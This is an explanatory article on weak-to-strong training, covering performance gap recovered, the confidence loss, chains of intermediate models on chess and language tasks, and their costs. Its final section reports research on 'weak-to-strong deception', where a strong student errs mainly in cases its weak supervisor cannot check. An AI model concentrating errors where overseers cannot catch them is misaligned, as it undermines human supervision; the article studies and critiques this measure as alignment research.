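# Bootstrapping through intermediate model sizes and other training procedures for weak-to-strong transfer

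## Weak-to-strong training and four ways to change it

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model on labels produced by a less capable one, in the hope that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. Interest in it comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers steer language models in large part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. They may not be able to if they have to judge a million lines of intricate code written by a system more able than any programmer.

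In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a stand-in for that situation which researchers could test immediately. In their paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small model replaces the human and a large model replaces the superhuman system. Most later work keeps this setup.

### Three models and one ratio

Every model in the setup starts out pretrained, which for a language model means that it has learned to predict the next piece of text across a vast corpus. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for one task, and it normally adjusts all of the model's weights. For each task the team needed three fine-tuned models:

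- The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels for one half of the data. It then labels the other half, which it has not seen, and gets some of it wrong.
- The strong student is a much larger model fine-tuned on those weak labels. It never receives a correct label, except where the supervisor happened to be right.
- The strong ceiling is a second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. It shows roughly what the student could have reached with a perfect supervisor.

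On the language tasks, the weak labels were soft labels, meaning probabilities instead of a simple "correct" or "incorrect". If the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student is trained on 0.7, so the label preserves the supervisor's uncertainty.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

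In a small image-recognition experiment by the same team, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6% on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The student was a linear probe on DINO ViT-B/8, a stronger vision model. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) while the model stays unchanged. The probe scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of 41.5%.

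A less capable DINO model reached only 60.7% under the same supervisor, but its PGR was higher, about 58%, because its own ceiling was just 63.7%. PGR measures how much of a student's possible improvement over its supervisor a procedure achieves, not which student is better, so comparing procedures that change the ceiling also requires the raw scores.

The ceiling is also not a true upper limit. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of open models and 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. But the supervisors got some questions right that the ceiling models got wrong, so a model that combined the correct answers of both would have scored 89.2%. On these averages, the students closed 46% of the gap to the ceiling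 and 33% of the gap to the combined score.

### Why a student might surpass its supervisor, and why it might not

The hopeful argument is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. A model that has learned to write complicated code in pretraining has probably also learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate which task is wanted, and partly wrong labels may do that well enough.

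*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers used two open language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, which have hundreds of snapshots saved during pretraining. On each snapshot, they trained a linear probe to judge which responses are more helpful or less harmful, using weak labels from a much smaller model. Roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 snapshots failed to beat this supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and the gain then levelled off. The snapshots differed only in the amount of pretraining, so the ability to outdo the supervisor must have come from pretraining.

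Prior knowledge probably does not explain all of the students' gains. Goel and colleagues sorted their test questions by which models had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, and they cannot have learned those answers from the supervisor. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which the team attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of the 42.2% may come from ordinary variation between training runs, since the questions had only two possible answers. The same experiments also showed larger gains where supervisor and student initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

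*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical model in which the student learns the easy, task-specific part from its teacher and brings the hard, general part from its own pretraining. In this model, too much training on the teacher's output can erase the hard part.

The training objective pushes the student towards copying its supervisor. A student that reproduced every weak label, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero. OpenAI's students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have adopted some of the errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy, measured against correct labels, often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling,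 but finding that point requires the correct labels that the setup withholds. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same overfitting in mathematics, and also found that simply discarding the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student does badly on hard ones.

One 2023 result was that larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is consistent with this, since it predicts that students correct the weak model's mistakes when those mistakes are hard for them to fit. How much a student improves on its labels therefore depends on the kind of mistakes they contain as well as the number.

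### The 2023 starting point

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested direct transfer, a single training step from weak supervisor to strong student, on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to produce the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. RLHF uses a reward model's scores as the signal that trains the assistant. The data for this task were the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

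| Task | PGR with direct transfer | Effect of a larger student under the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, which nobody had strong reason to expect from such a plain method. The reward-modelling figure is the discouraging one, because that task is closest to what alignment work needs. In chess, PGR overstates how well some students did, since a few with very weak supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

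EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, replicated the basic effect. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover.

Methods that people designed and tuned have continued to perform poorly on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, brought no significant gain. A high PGR on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence that a method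 will work on another pair, and this applies to any variant of the basic procedure.

### The confidence loss

The main rival to the procedures described below changes only the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. OpenAI's team called it an auxiliary confidence loss. The student no longer aims at the weak label alone. Its target is a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot \text{student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1}$$

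Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes". With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor. The team raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which stopped the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything.

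For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method needs no extra model or data, so a procedure that needs more resources would have to perform very well to justify them on these tasks.

With small students, however, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In EleutherAI's replication it beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, too narrow a margin to rule out chance (p = 0.135), and *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found only a slight benefit. These results don't contradict the original one, because the original gain was large only across large gaps in model size, and the later tests used much smaller gaps. The method's balancing step suits classification with a few possible answers and does not carry over easily to free text. According to OpenAI's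 announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

### Where the analogy with human supervisors breaks

Burns and colleagues named two respects in which a small model supervising a large one differs from a person supervising a superhuman system.

One difference between these experiments and the future problem is how easy the supervisor is to imitate. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people will say, including their mistakes, but nothing comparable teaches today's strong models to predict the errors of small models. A future system could therefore copy human judgement far more readily than the students in these experiments copy their supervisors. When the team made copying trivial by including the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, the average PGR of direct transfer dropped to almost zero.

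The other is pretraining leakage. The strong models' pretraining text already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, such as simple science questions, so the student may be recalling behaviour it has seen. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in any human text and might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment was partly a check on this. The DINO models had learned from images without category labels, and their probes still beat the supervisor by a wide margin. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single experiment in image recognition.

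Both differences probably make the measured PGR too optimistic as a forecast for human supervisors.

### Four changes to the procedure

A chain, also called bootstrapping, changes which model supervises the strong student. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger intermediate model, which then labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. Before the 2023 experiments, people had already proposed aligning a slightly superhuman system first and using it to help align the next. Chains should suit tasks on which direct transfer works across small gaps between supervisor and student but fails across large ones, and OpenAI's team did see improvement on chess. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds a filter, so that each model in the chain passes on only the labels that a separate predictor rates as likely to be right. Every link requires another round of training and labelling.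 Errors can be corrected or accumulate at each link, and the case for chains largely depends on which happens.

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) changes how the student learns from the labels but keeps the labels the same. It first trains a linear probe on the frozen model, then fine-tunes all the weights, starting from that probe. This is meant to keep early fine-tuning from damaging what the model learned in pretraining. OpenAI's team tried it briefly and saw no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

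Generative fine-tuning trains the student on the task's texts before any training on weak labels. It uses the ordinary next-token objective, which requires no judgement of which texts are good. This should make the relevant distinctions more prominent in the student's activations, and so easier to elicit with weak labels. In 2023 it raised PGR on reward modelling, the task on which direct transfer had done worst.

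The last change is to use several weak supervisors. Their labels can be pooled, weighted by how trustworthy each supervisor is, or taken from whichever supervisor suits each example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains the student and the weights together. This usually came to favour the most accurate supervisor, even though the method had no information about which one that was. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) notes that most such methods still set their weights by hand or by rule of thumb, and argues that the right choice depends on the student being trained.

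## OpenAI's chain of models on chess puzzles

The idea behind chains is older than weak-to-strong training. In *Capability amplification*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a process he had earlier called "bootstrapping", a name he dropped as too broad. A developer starts with a weak AI system and uses it many times to build a better but much slower system. The slow system then guides the training of a new, fast one, and the developer repeats the process.

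Christiano's example is a question-answering system that doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Together they have answered a question that the system could not answer alone, so they can supervise a slightly better successor. Such a chain may get stuck below a level of ability that no amount of amplification can reach, which Christiano calls an obstruction. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar training method, which builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier subproblems.

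Burns and colleagues kept the series of small steps but left out the amplification. In their chain, each model labels data for the next, with no extra thinking time and no person combining its answers. Any improvement therefore has to come from a student doing better than the labels it trains on. If a student only copies its supervisor, that step adds training without improving the result.

Image recognition offers a closer precedent. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained EfficientNet-B7 on the labelled photographs of ImageNet and had it label about 300 million other images. They discarded the images it labelled with low confidence, then trained a larger model, EfficientNet-L2, on the remaining labels and the correct ImageNet ones. That L2 then labelled images to train a second L2, and the second did the same for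 a third. The three L2 models scored 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, against 85.5% for an L2 trained only on the correct labels. The third round also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each batch, so its 0.3-point gain may not come from better labels.

This was an easier problem than OpenAI's. Correct labels stayed in the training mix in every round, which limits how far errors can build up, and only the first round moved to a larger model. The teacher also labelled clean images, while the student had to match those labels on distorted images with parts of its network randomly switched off. In a test with smaller models, the procedure beat training on correct labels alone by 1.1 points with this noise and by 0.3 points without it. OpenAI's 2023 chain had neither the correct labels nor the noise, but its students were pretrained, whereas Xie's team started each student from random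 weights in its main experiments.

### The experiment step by step

Chess was the natural place to try a chain because direct transfer weakened so much there when the gap between models was large. The puzzles came from lichess.org. Each consists of a position and the best way to continue, and the model received the position as text listing the moves that led to it. The GPT-4 models were pretrained on many games in this notation, all by players rated at least 1800. Those games record the moves people played, but solving a puzzle requires finding the best move.

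A chain in general runs M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ, from the smallest model to the largest. OpenAI's chess chains had three training steps and so two intermediate models:

1. M₁ trains on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. M₁ labels 50,000 new puzzles, and M₂ trains on those labels.
3. M₂ labels another 50,000 new puzzles, and M₃ trains on those.
4. M₃ labels a further 50,000, and M₄, the final student, trains on those.

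Each student starts as the ordinary pretrained model of its size and learns from the previous model only through that model's labels. Each step uses new puzzles, which is a sensible precaution because a model labelling the puzzles it had just trained on would probably repeat many of its supervisor's answers from memory.

The labels were greedy, meaning that each one was the supervisor's single most likely move. Unlike the soft labels used on the language tasks, they omitted the supervisor's probabilities for other moves, so the student couldn't learn from its uncertainty. At each step, the team trained for five passes through the data without early stopping. On the language tasks, it trained for two passes and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop early. The chess students therefore had more opportunity to learn their supervisors' mistakes.

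Each model's final score was how often its most likely move was the correct first move on 5,000 test puzzles. Many puzzles take several moves to solve, but only the first move counted.

### What the chain achieved

With direct transfer from the same weak supervisor, accuracy barely rose beyond medium-sized students. Larger students had higher ceilings, so their PGR fell. With the chain, accuracy kept rising up to the largest student, where the advantage over direct transfer was greatest. Burns and colleagues plotted these results as curves and gave no single figure for the gain. The chain was the best on chess of the methods they compared for a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor.

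Large chess students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, as on the language tasks, so copying too faithfully does not explain their failure. Lower agreement went together with a higher PGR on the language tasks but a lower one on chess. Many of the moves on which a large chess student departed from its supervisor must therefore have been wrong as well.

The pretrained models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning, and larger models could solve more, so a few students of very weak supervisors played worse after training than before. PGR doesn't show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the large model solves 35% before fine-tuning and 60% after training on correct answers. A student that ends at 30% has a PGR of 0.25, even though training lowered its accuracy by five percentage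 points. It therefore helps to compare a chain's final student with the model before fine-tuning, as well as with the student from direct transfer and the strong ceiling.

Another experiment may help explain why labels from a very weak supervisor are of limited use. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by how well people do on it. The team fine-tuned models on easy puzzles only, this time with correct answers, and tested them on the full range. The models did well on average, even when the training puzzles were very easy. On hard puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. If a weak supervisor is right mainly on easy puzzles, even its correct labels may teach a large student little about hard ones. A chain could help if each model produced correct labels for somewhat harder puzzles than the one before it. The team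 did not test this explanation, and a puzzle that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

### Language tasks and reward modelling

The team first got encouraging results from chains with linear probes, which it used to try out ideas quickly. With full fine-tuning, chains brought only small improvements on the language tasks in preliminary experiments, and none on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising. On chess, PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student widens, so several small steps should do better than one large one. PGR rises with the gap on the language tasks and stays about the same on reward modelling, so a large step carries no penalty that a chain could avoid. They concluded that chains can help in some settings, but that a plain chain would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

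The explanation is reasonable for the language tasks. For reward modelling it is incomplete, as a little algebra shows.

### When a two-step chain wins

Take a chain with one intermediate model. Let *w* be the weak supervisor's score, *c*₁ the intermediate model's ceiling and *c*₂ the final student's ceiling. The first step recovers a share *p*₁ of the gap between *w* and *c*₁, which gives the intermediate model a score of

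$$s_1 = w + p_1(c_1 - w)$$

The second step recovers a share *p*₂ of the gap between that score and the final ceiling:

$$s_2 = s_1 + p_2(c_2 - s_1)$$

The final student is then (1 − *p*₂)(*c*₂ − *s*₁) short of its ceiling. Let *r* = (*c*₁ − *w*)/(*c*₂ − *w*), which is how far up the whole gap the intermediate ceiling lies. The distance *c*₂ − *s*₁ equals (*c*₂ − *w*)(1 − *p*₁*r*). Dividing the shortfall by the whole gap and subtracting from 1 gives

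$$\text{PGR of the chain} = 1 - (1-p_2)(1-p_1 r)$$

The chain wins if this is larger than the PGR of direct transfer between the same supervisor and the same final student.

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor scores 20, the intermediate ceiling is 40 and the final ceiling is 60, so *r* is 0.5. If each step recovers 0.4 of its own gap, the intermediate model reaches 28 and the final student reaches 28 + 0.4 × 32 = 40.8. Judging that result requires comparing it with the score direct transfer would have reached.

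| Route from 20 towards a ceiling of 60 | Final score | Overall PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer that recovers little | 28 | 0.20 |
| Direct transfer that recovers half | 40 | 0.50 |
| Chain, both steps recover 0.4 | 40.8 | 0.52 |
| Chain, second step recovers only 0.2 | 34.4 | 0.36 |
| Chain, second step recovers nothing | 28 | 0.20 |

The chain is far ahead of direct training when the direct PGR is 0.2, which resembles chess across a large gap. When the direct PGR is 0.5, which resembles the language tasks with a large student, the chain is ahead by less than a point, and it falls behind if *p*₂ drops below 0.375.

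This makes *p*₂ the number to worry about, and it is easy to get wrong. The obvious estimate, from a direct-transfer experiment between models of the second and third sizes, can mislead because the supervisor in that experiment has trained on correct labels. In the example, that supervisor would score 40, while the chain's intermediate model, which has trained on weak labels, scores 28. The intermediate model also makes different mistakes, some of which it has learned from the first supervisor.

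Even a supervisor with the right score could give the wrong *p*₂. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this for a simplified student, a linear learner scored by squared error. In one example, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The student does worse when it can represent the supervisors' large errors, because it learns those and filters out the rest. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuned language models, but Burns and colleagues saw something similar with linear probes. A student hardly improved on the labels when it could reproduce its supervisor's errors perfectly, but it improved a great deal when the labels were equally accurate and their errors were random.

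The only safe way to find *p*₂ is therefore to train the intermediate model inside the chain, let it supervise the final student, and score the result. Scoring requires correct test answers, which researchers have for chess but nobody will have for tasks that people cannot judge. For those tasks, the formula can only show which assumptions a chain depends on.

The formula also shows that the explanation for reward modelling is incomplete. If PGR is the same, *p*, for every pair of models, the chain recovers *p* + *pr*(1 − *p*), which is always more than *p*. A chain should therefore help even when the size of the gap makes no difference to PGR, because the second step recovers part of what the first left. With the 10% PGR typical of reward modelling and *r* at 0.5, the chain should reach 14.5%, but the team saw no improvement. The gain may have been too small to notice, since it would be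 less than half a point if supervisor and ceiling were 10 points apart. Alternatively, the intermediate reward model may have been a worse teacher than one trained on correct labels. A fall in *p*₂ from 0.10 to about 0.05 would cancel the gain. The published results do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

On the language tasks, by contrast, direct transfer to a large student already works well. If direct transfer recovers 0.5 of the performance gap and each of two shorter steps recovers only 0.3, the chain recovers about 0.41 in total, which is less than direct transfer. The small gains that the team observed suggest that the steps recovered somewhat more than in this example.

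If the recovery rate stayed constant, adding more models to the chain would keep raising the final score. In the invented case, adding a model with a ceiling of 30 before the one with a ceiling of 40 lifts the final score from 40.8 to 42.2 if every step still recovers 0.4 of its gap. Even making the single intermediate model as large as the final student would help, since *r* would then be 1 and the chain's PGR would rise to 0.64. A constant rate is hard to believe in that case, because a second model of the same size is likely to share most of the first one's weaknesses. Noisy Student's later rounds also trained a student the same size as its teacher, and the second round added only half a point, even with correct labels and noise to help.

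### What a chain costs

For the chess experiment, the count is simple.

| | Direct transfer | Chain with two intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Models to fine-tune | 2 | 4 |
| Labelling passes | 1 | 3 |
| Puzzles with correct answers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fresh puzzles for weak labels | 50,000 | 150,000 |

Measuring the PGR of every step requires a ceiling model for each student, so it takes three ceiling models instead of one. They are needed only for this measurement, and the chain itself doesn't use them.

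The intermediate models take less compute to train than the final student because they are smaller. If each model takes ten times as much compute to train as the one before, the two intermediate models add 11% to the compute needed to train the final student. Labelling also runs on the smaller models. The training runs cannot be done in parallel to save time, because each model has to finish training before it can label data for the next. A chain also needs suitable pretrained models of intermediate size.

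The supply of fresh data may be the tighter limit. Chess puzzles are plentiful and the later steps need no human labels, but a specialised task may not have three times as many unlabelled examples to spare. The tripled data may also make the comparison with direct transfer unfair. The final student in the chain trains on 50,000 puzzles, the same number as in direct transfer, but the first supervisor could instead label all 150,000 puzzles for the large student directly. A strict test of the chain would include this alternative, which might help the student or might only make it copy the supervisor's errors more closely.

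### Whether smaller gaps transfer better

The chess results are fairly clean evidence that supervision works better when the gap between supervisor and student is small, because PGR fell as the student grew while the supervisor stayed the same. Most later evidence is harder to interpret.

In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), for example, a larger student model learns from responses written by a small supervisor model that has already been through preference training. The method shifts the supervisor's word choices towards those that preference training made more likely, which is meant to produce cleaner examples. The researchers measured how often a judge model preferred the student's responses to those of a fixed reference model. Students with 7 billion parameters improved much more when the supervisor also had 7 billion than when it had 1.5 billion, and the researchers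 concluded that smaller gaps between supervisor and student work better.

But the comparison changes both the gap and the supervisor's ability. With the student fixed, narrowing the gap requires a larger supervisor, which is usually better at the task, so better teaching alone could explain the result. In the same work, the gains were also larger when a 3-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model taught a 3-billion one, but that comparison also changes more than one thing, because both models differ.

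Its main results don't show a consistent penalty for a gap either. In the Qwen family, a 3-billion-parameter model that learned from its own responses gained 22.7 points, while a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the 3-billion one gained 17.5. In the Llama family, the larger student gained more, 15.1 points compared with 12.8 for self-training. These are gains over the student's own starting score, so they are not PGRs and do not fit into the formula above.

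*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) comes closer to separating the teacher's effect from the student's by varying the sizes of both while giving every model the same amount of training text. The students learned from their teachers' predictions during pretraining, so they had no earlier knowledge for a weak teacher to draw out. Teachers the same size as the student helped at every size. Smaller teachers still improved performance on other kinds of text and on practical tasks, but struggled to improve it on text like the training data, especially for large students. The largest student, with 8 billion parameters, did worse on such text with every smaller teacher, even the one closest in size, so a small size gap did not guarantee an improvement.

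Teachers can also be too weak to help much. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) found this for image models, although moderately weaker teachers sped up training considerably. This result concerns how fast a student reaches a given accuracy and doesn't show how good the student finally becomes.

Deciding whether to use a chain requires comparing two routes between the same endpoints, which none of these three studies does. The 2023 chess experiment did keep the first supervisor and the final student fixed and change only the route between them. Later chess experiments in *Trust Functions* also favoured chaining. Training on filtered labels worked better with a chain than without one, and the chain's lead grew with each link. But in a mathematics test in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), every chain peaked below direct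 transfer.

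## Language-model chains with one intermediate model

In 2024, two teams built language-model chains with one intermediate model and measured side effects that PGR does not capture. One tested whether the student learns its supervisor's factual errors along with the intended behaviour. The other examined where a student makes mistakes when it must satisfy two goals at once. In 2025, a third team measured only accuracy, but it also changed how each student uses its supervisor's answers.

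### Learning a style without the errors

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. This task separates style from factual knowledge, which most tasks mix. The weak supervisor supplies a style that the student doesn't use by default, while the student already knows more facts than the supervisor. A good procedure should transfer the style without changing the student's factual knowledge.

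The supervisors were four small open models instructed to answer like pirates. They usually used a pirate voice but often got the facts wrong. For example, when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The training set had only 100 questions, and the student's instructions didn't mention pirates. GPT-4o then rated the student's answers from 1 to 10, separately for content and style, on 100 questions each from the benchmarks TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. In one example, a GPT-3.5 Turbo student of Falcon answered that porcupines attack by shooting their quills. It got 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

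Direct training on the supervisors' answers pushed content scores well below those of the untrained model, and the damage grew as the supervisor got worse. The team published these results as plots without exact figures. It then tried three alternatives on GPT-4o mini:

- In the chain, the weak supervisor trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini.
- Data doubling stood in for the confidence loss, which the team could not run because it had no access to the models' weights. Each training question came with two answers, one from the weak supervisor and one from the strong model.
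- Refinement was the team's own method. The strong model saw a few of the supervisor's questions and answers, usually five, and then answered a new question itself. The team fine-tuned it on these new answers instead of the supervisor's.

The scores on TruthfulQA, with content first and style second, were:

| Weak supervisor | Chain | Data doubling | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 | 7.33 / 7.99 |
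| Gemma 2B | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 | 7.07 / 7.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 | 7.07 / 7.85 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 | 7.58 / 5.70 |

The chain transferred the style as well as refinement did (both averaged 7.3), but it averaged 3.8 on content, against 7.3 for refinement. On AlpacaEval, the chain scored higher than refinement on style (7.0 against 5.7) but much lower on content (5.2 against 8.2). Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain partly protects against lost accuracy but still passes on too much of the supervisor's error.

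Their theory suggests why. In a simplified linear model, a student trained on weak labels ends up, on average, as a blend:

$$\text{student} = \gamma \cdot \text{weak supervisor} + (1-\gamma)\cdot \text{original strong model}$$

γ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when training keeps the student closer to its starting point. No value of γ gives both the right style and the right facts, because the supervisor has only the right style and the original model has only the right facts. Data doubling in effect lowers γ, which is consistent with its good content scores and poor style.

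If γ is 0.8 at both steps, applying the formula twice lowers the first supervisor's share of the final student from 80% to 64%, and the rest comes from the two larger models. A chain would therefore dilute the first supervisor's errors somewhat, but also its style by the same amount.

Refinement avoids the blend because the strong model writes the labels itself and takes only the style from the examples. Its content scores varied little between supervisors. This works for a pirate voice, which a strong model can recognise from five examples, but may work less well for a skill that is harder to infer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines the limits of such methods.

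A second task in the same work has no chain, but it does have figures for direct training. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on short biographies of famous women that contained deliberate errors, to try to make it write about women more often. Its accuracy fell from 8.76 to 6.81 out of 10. When the model first improved the biographies and was then trained on its own versions, its accuracy was 8.77. The share of its stories about women rose from 92% to 98% with this method and to 100% with direct training.

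The chain's extra round of training and labelling cost very little because it used only 100 questions, and the team spent about $160 in total on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But refinement is even cheaper because it needs no intermediate model, and it kept the facts intact. Both OpenAI models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated this chain with newer ones.

### Mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

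An average score also doesn't show which cases a student gets wrong. Errors are more worrying in cases beyond the supervisor's knowledge, because nobody would catch them there. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) called a concentration of errors in such cases "weak-to-strong deception" and tested whether an intermediate model reduces it.

The main goal was harmlessness. Each example had a prompt and two responses, and the model had to prefer the harmless one. In the chain experiments, the team trained the models with SimPO, which raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward model. For the final student, the team added 4,000 human comparisons based on helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

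The team measured a model's confidence in the correct response on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much more probability the model assigns to that response than to the other. They defined a model as "knowing" a case if its confidence is at least 0.75. They used versions of the weak and strong models trained on correct labels to determine which cases each model "knows".

The score then compares two students trained with the same weak supervision, one for harmlessness alone and one for both goals. A case is spoiled if the first student gets it right and the second gets it wrong.

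$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{spoiled cases that the strong model knows and the weak model does not}}{\text{all spoiled cases}}$$

One prompt asked for ways to steal electricity from a utility company. The weak model, GPT-2, had a confidence of 0.43 in the harmless response, while Mistral-7B trained on correct labels had a confidence of 0.99. A Mistral student of GPT-2 had a confidence of 0.53 when trained for harmlessness alone, which counts as correct, but 0.30 when it was also trained for helpfulness. The case therefore counts towards the score.

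"Deception" is too strong a word for what this measures. The student in the example was barely right, so a small push changed its answer. A weak supervisor's labels are least reliable on the cases it doesn't know, so a student probably learns those cases least firmly. A competing goal would then overturn those answers first, even if the student had no idea what its supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues found that the score rises with the gap in ability, and faster than the share of cases that only the strong model knows. They interpret this as a sign that stronger models are more prone to deceive, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the student learned these answers less firmly.

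For the chains, the team fixed Mistral-7B as the final student. It took each weaker model in its GPT-2 and OPT families as the first supervisor and tried every model in between as the intermediate:

1. The weak supervisor trains on 4,000 comparisons with correct labels.
2. It labels 4,000 new comparisons, and the intermediate model trains on those labels.
3. The intermediate model relabels the first 4,000, and Mistral trains on its labels together with the helpfulness data.

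Adding an intermediate model lowered the deception score in every case and raised accuracy on harmlessness. The team plotted these changes but did not list the figures, and described the effect on deception as limited. Accuracy had a lot of room to improve, because with direct transfer from the two smallest GPT-2 models, students had been less accurate than their supervisors.

The team tentatively suggests that fewer blind spots remain because the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weak supervisor's doesn't. The team always defined the blind spots by the original weak supervisor's knowledge, so the score can't have fallen merely because a more knowledgeable model replaced that supervisor in the formula.

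In the same experiments, keeping only the weak labels that were both correct and confident failed to reduce the score, which also fits the explanation. Filtering removes bad labels from the blind spots but adds no good ones, whereas a more knowledgeable intermediate model could supply some.

Neither point is a direct test. The team could have split the blind spots into cases the intermediate model knew and cases it didn't, then checked whether the improvement came from the first group. It would also have to count the spoiled answers, because the score is the share of them that fall in blind spots. For example, if helpfulness training spoils 100 answers and 40 are in blind spots, the score is 0.40. If using a chain raises the total to 125 but the same 40 are in blind spots, the score drops to 0.32 even though the student is no safer.

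The experiment has two other limitations. The conflicting goal appeared only in the last step, so the intermediate model was trained only on harmlessness labels. In a real chain, the conflict might arise at every step. Each experiment was also run only once because of the compute required.

Later work has studied the problem more than the remedy. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of a strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is close to undecided. They compared four training pipelines, some with reinforcement learning, and found that such errors correlated most strongly with how much the strong model's scores varied. All four pipelines go directly from the weak model to the strong one, so they don't test whether an intermediate model helps. The evidence that one helps still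 consists of the single runs from 2024.

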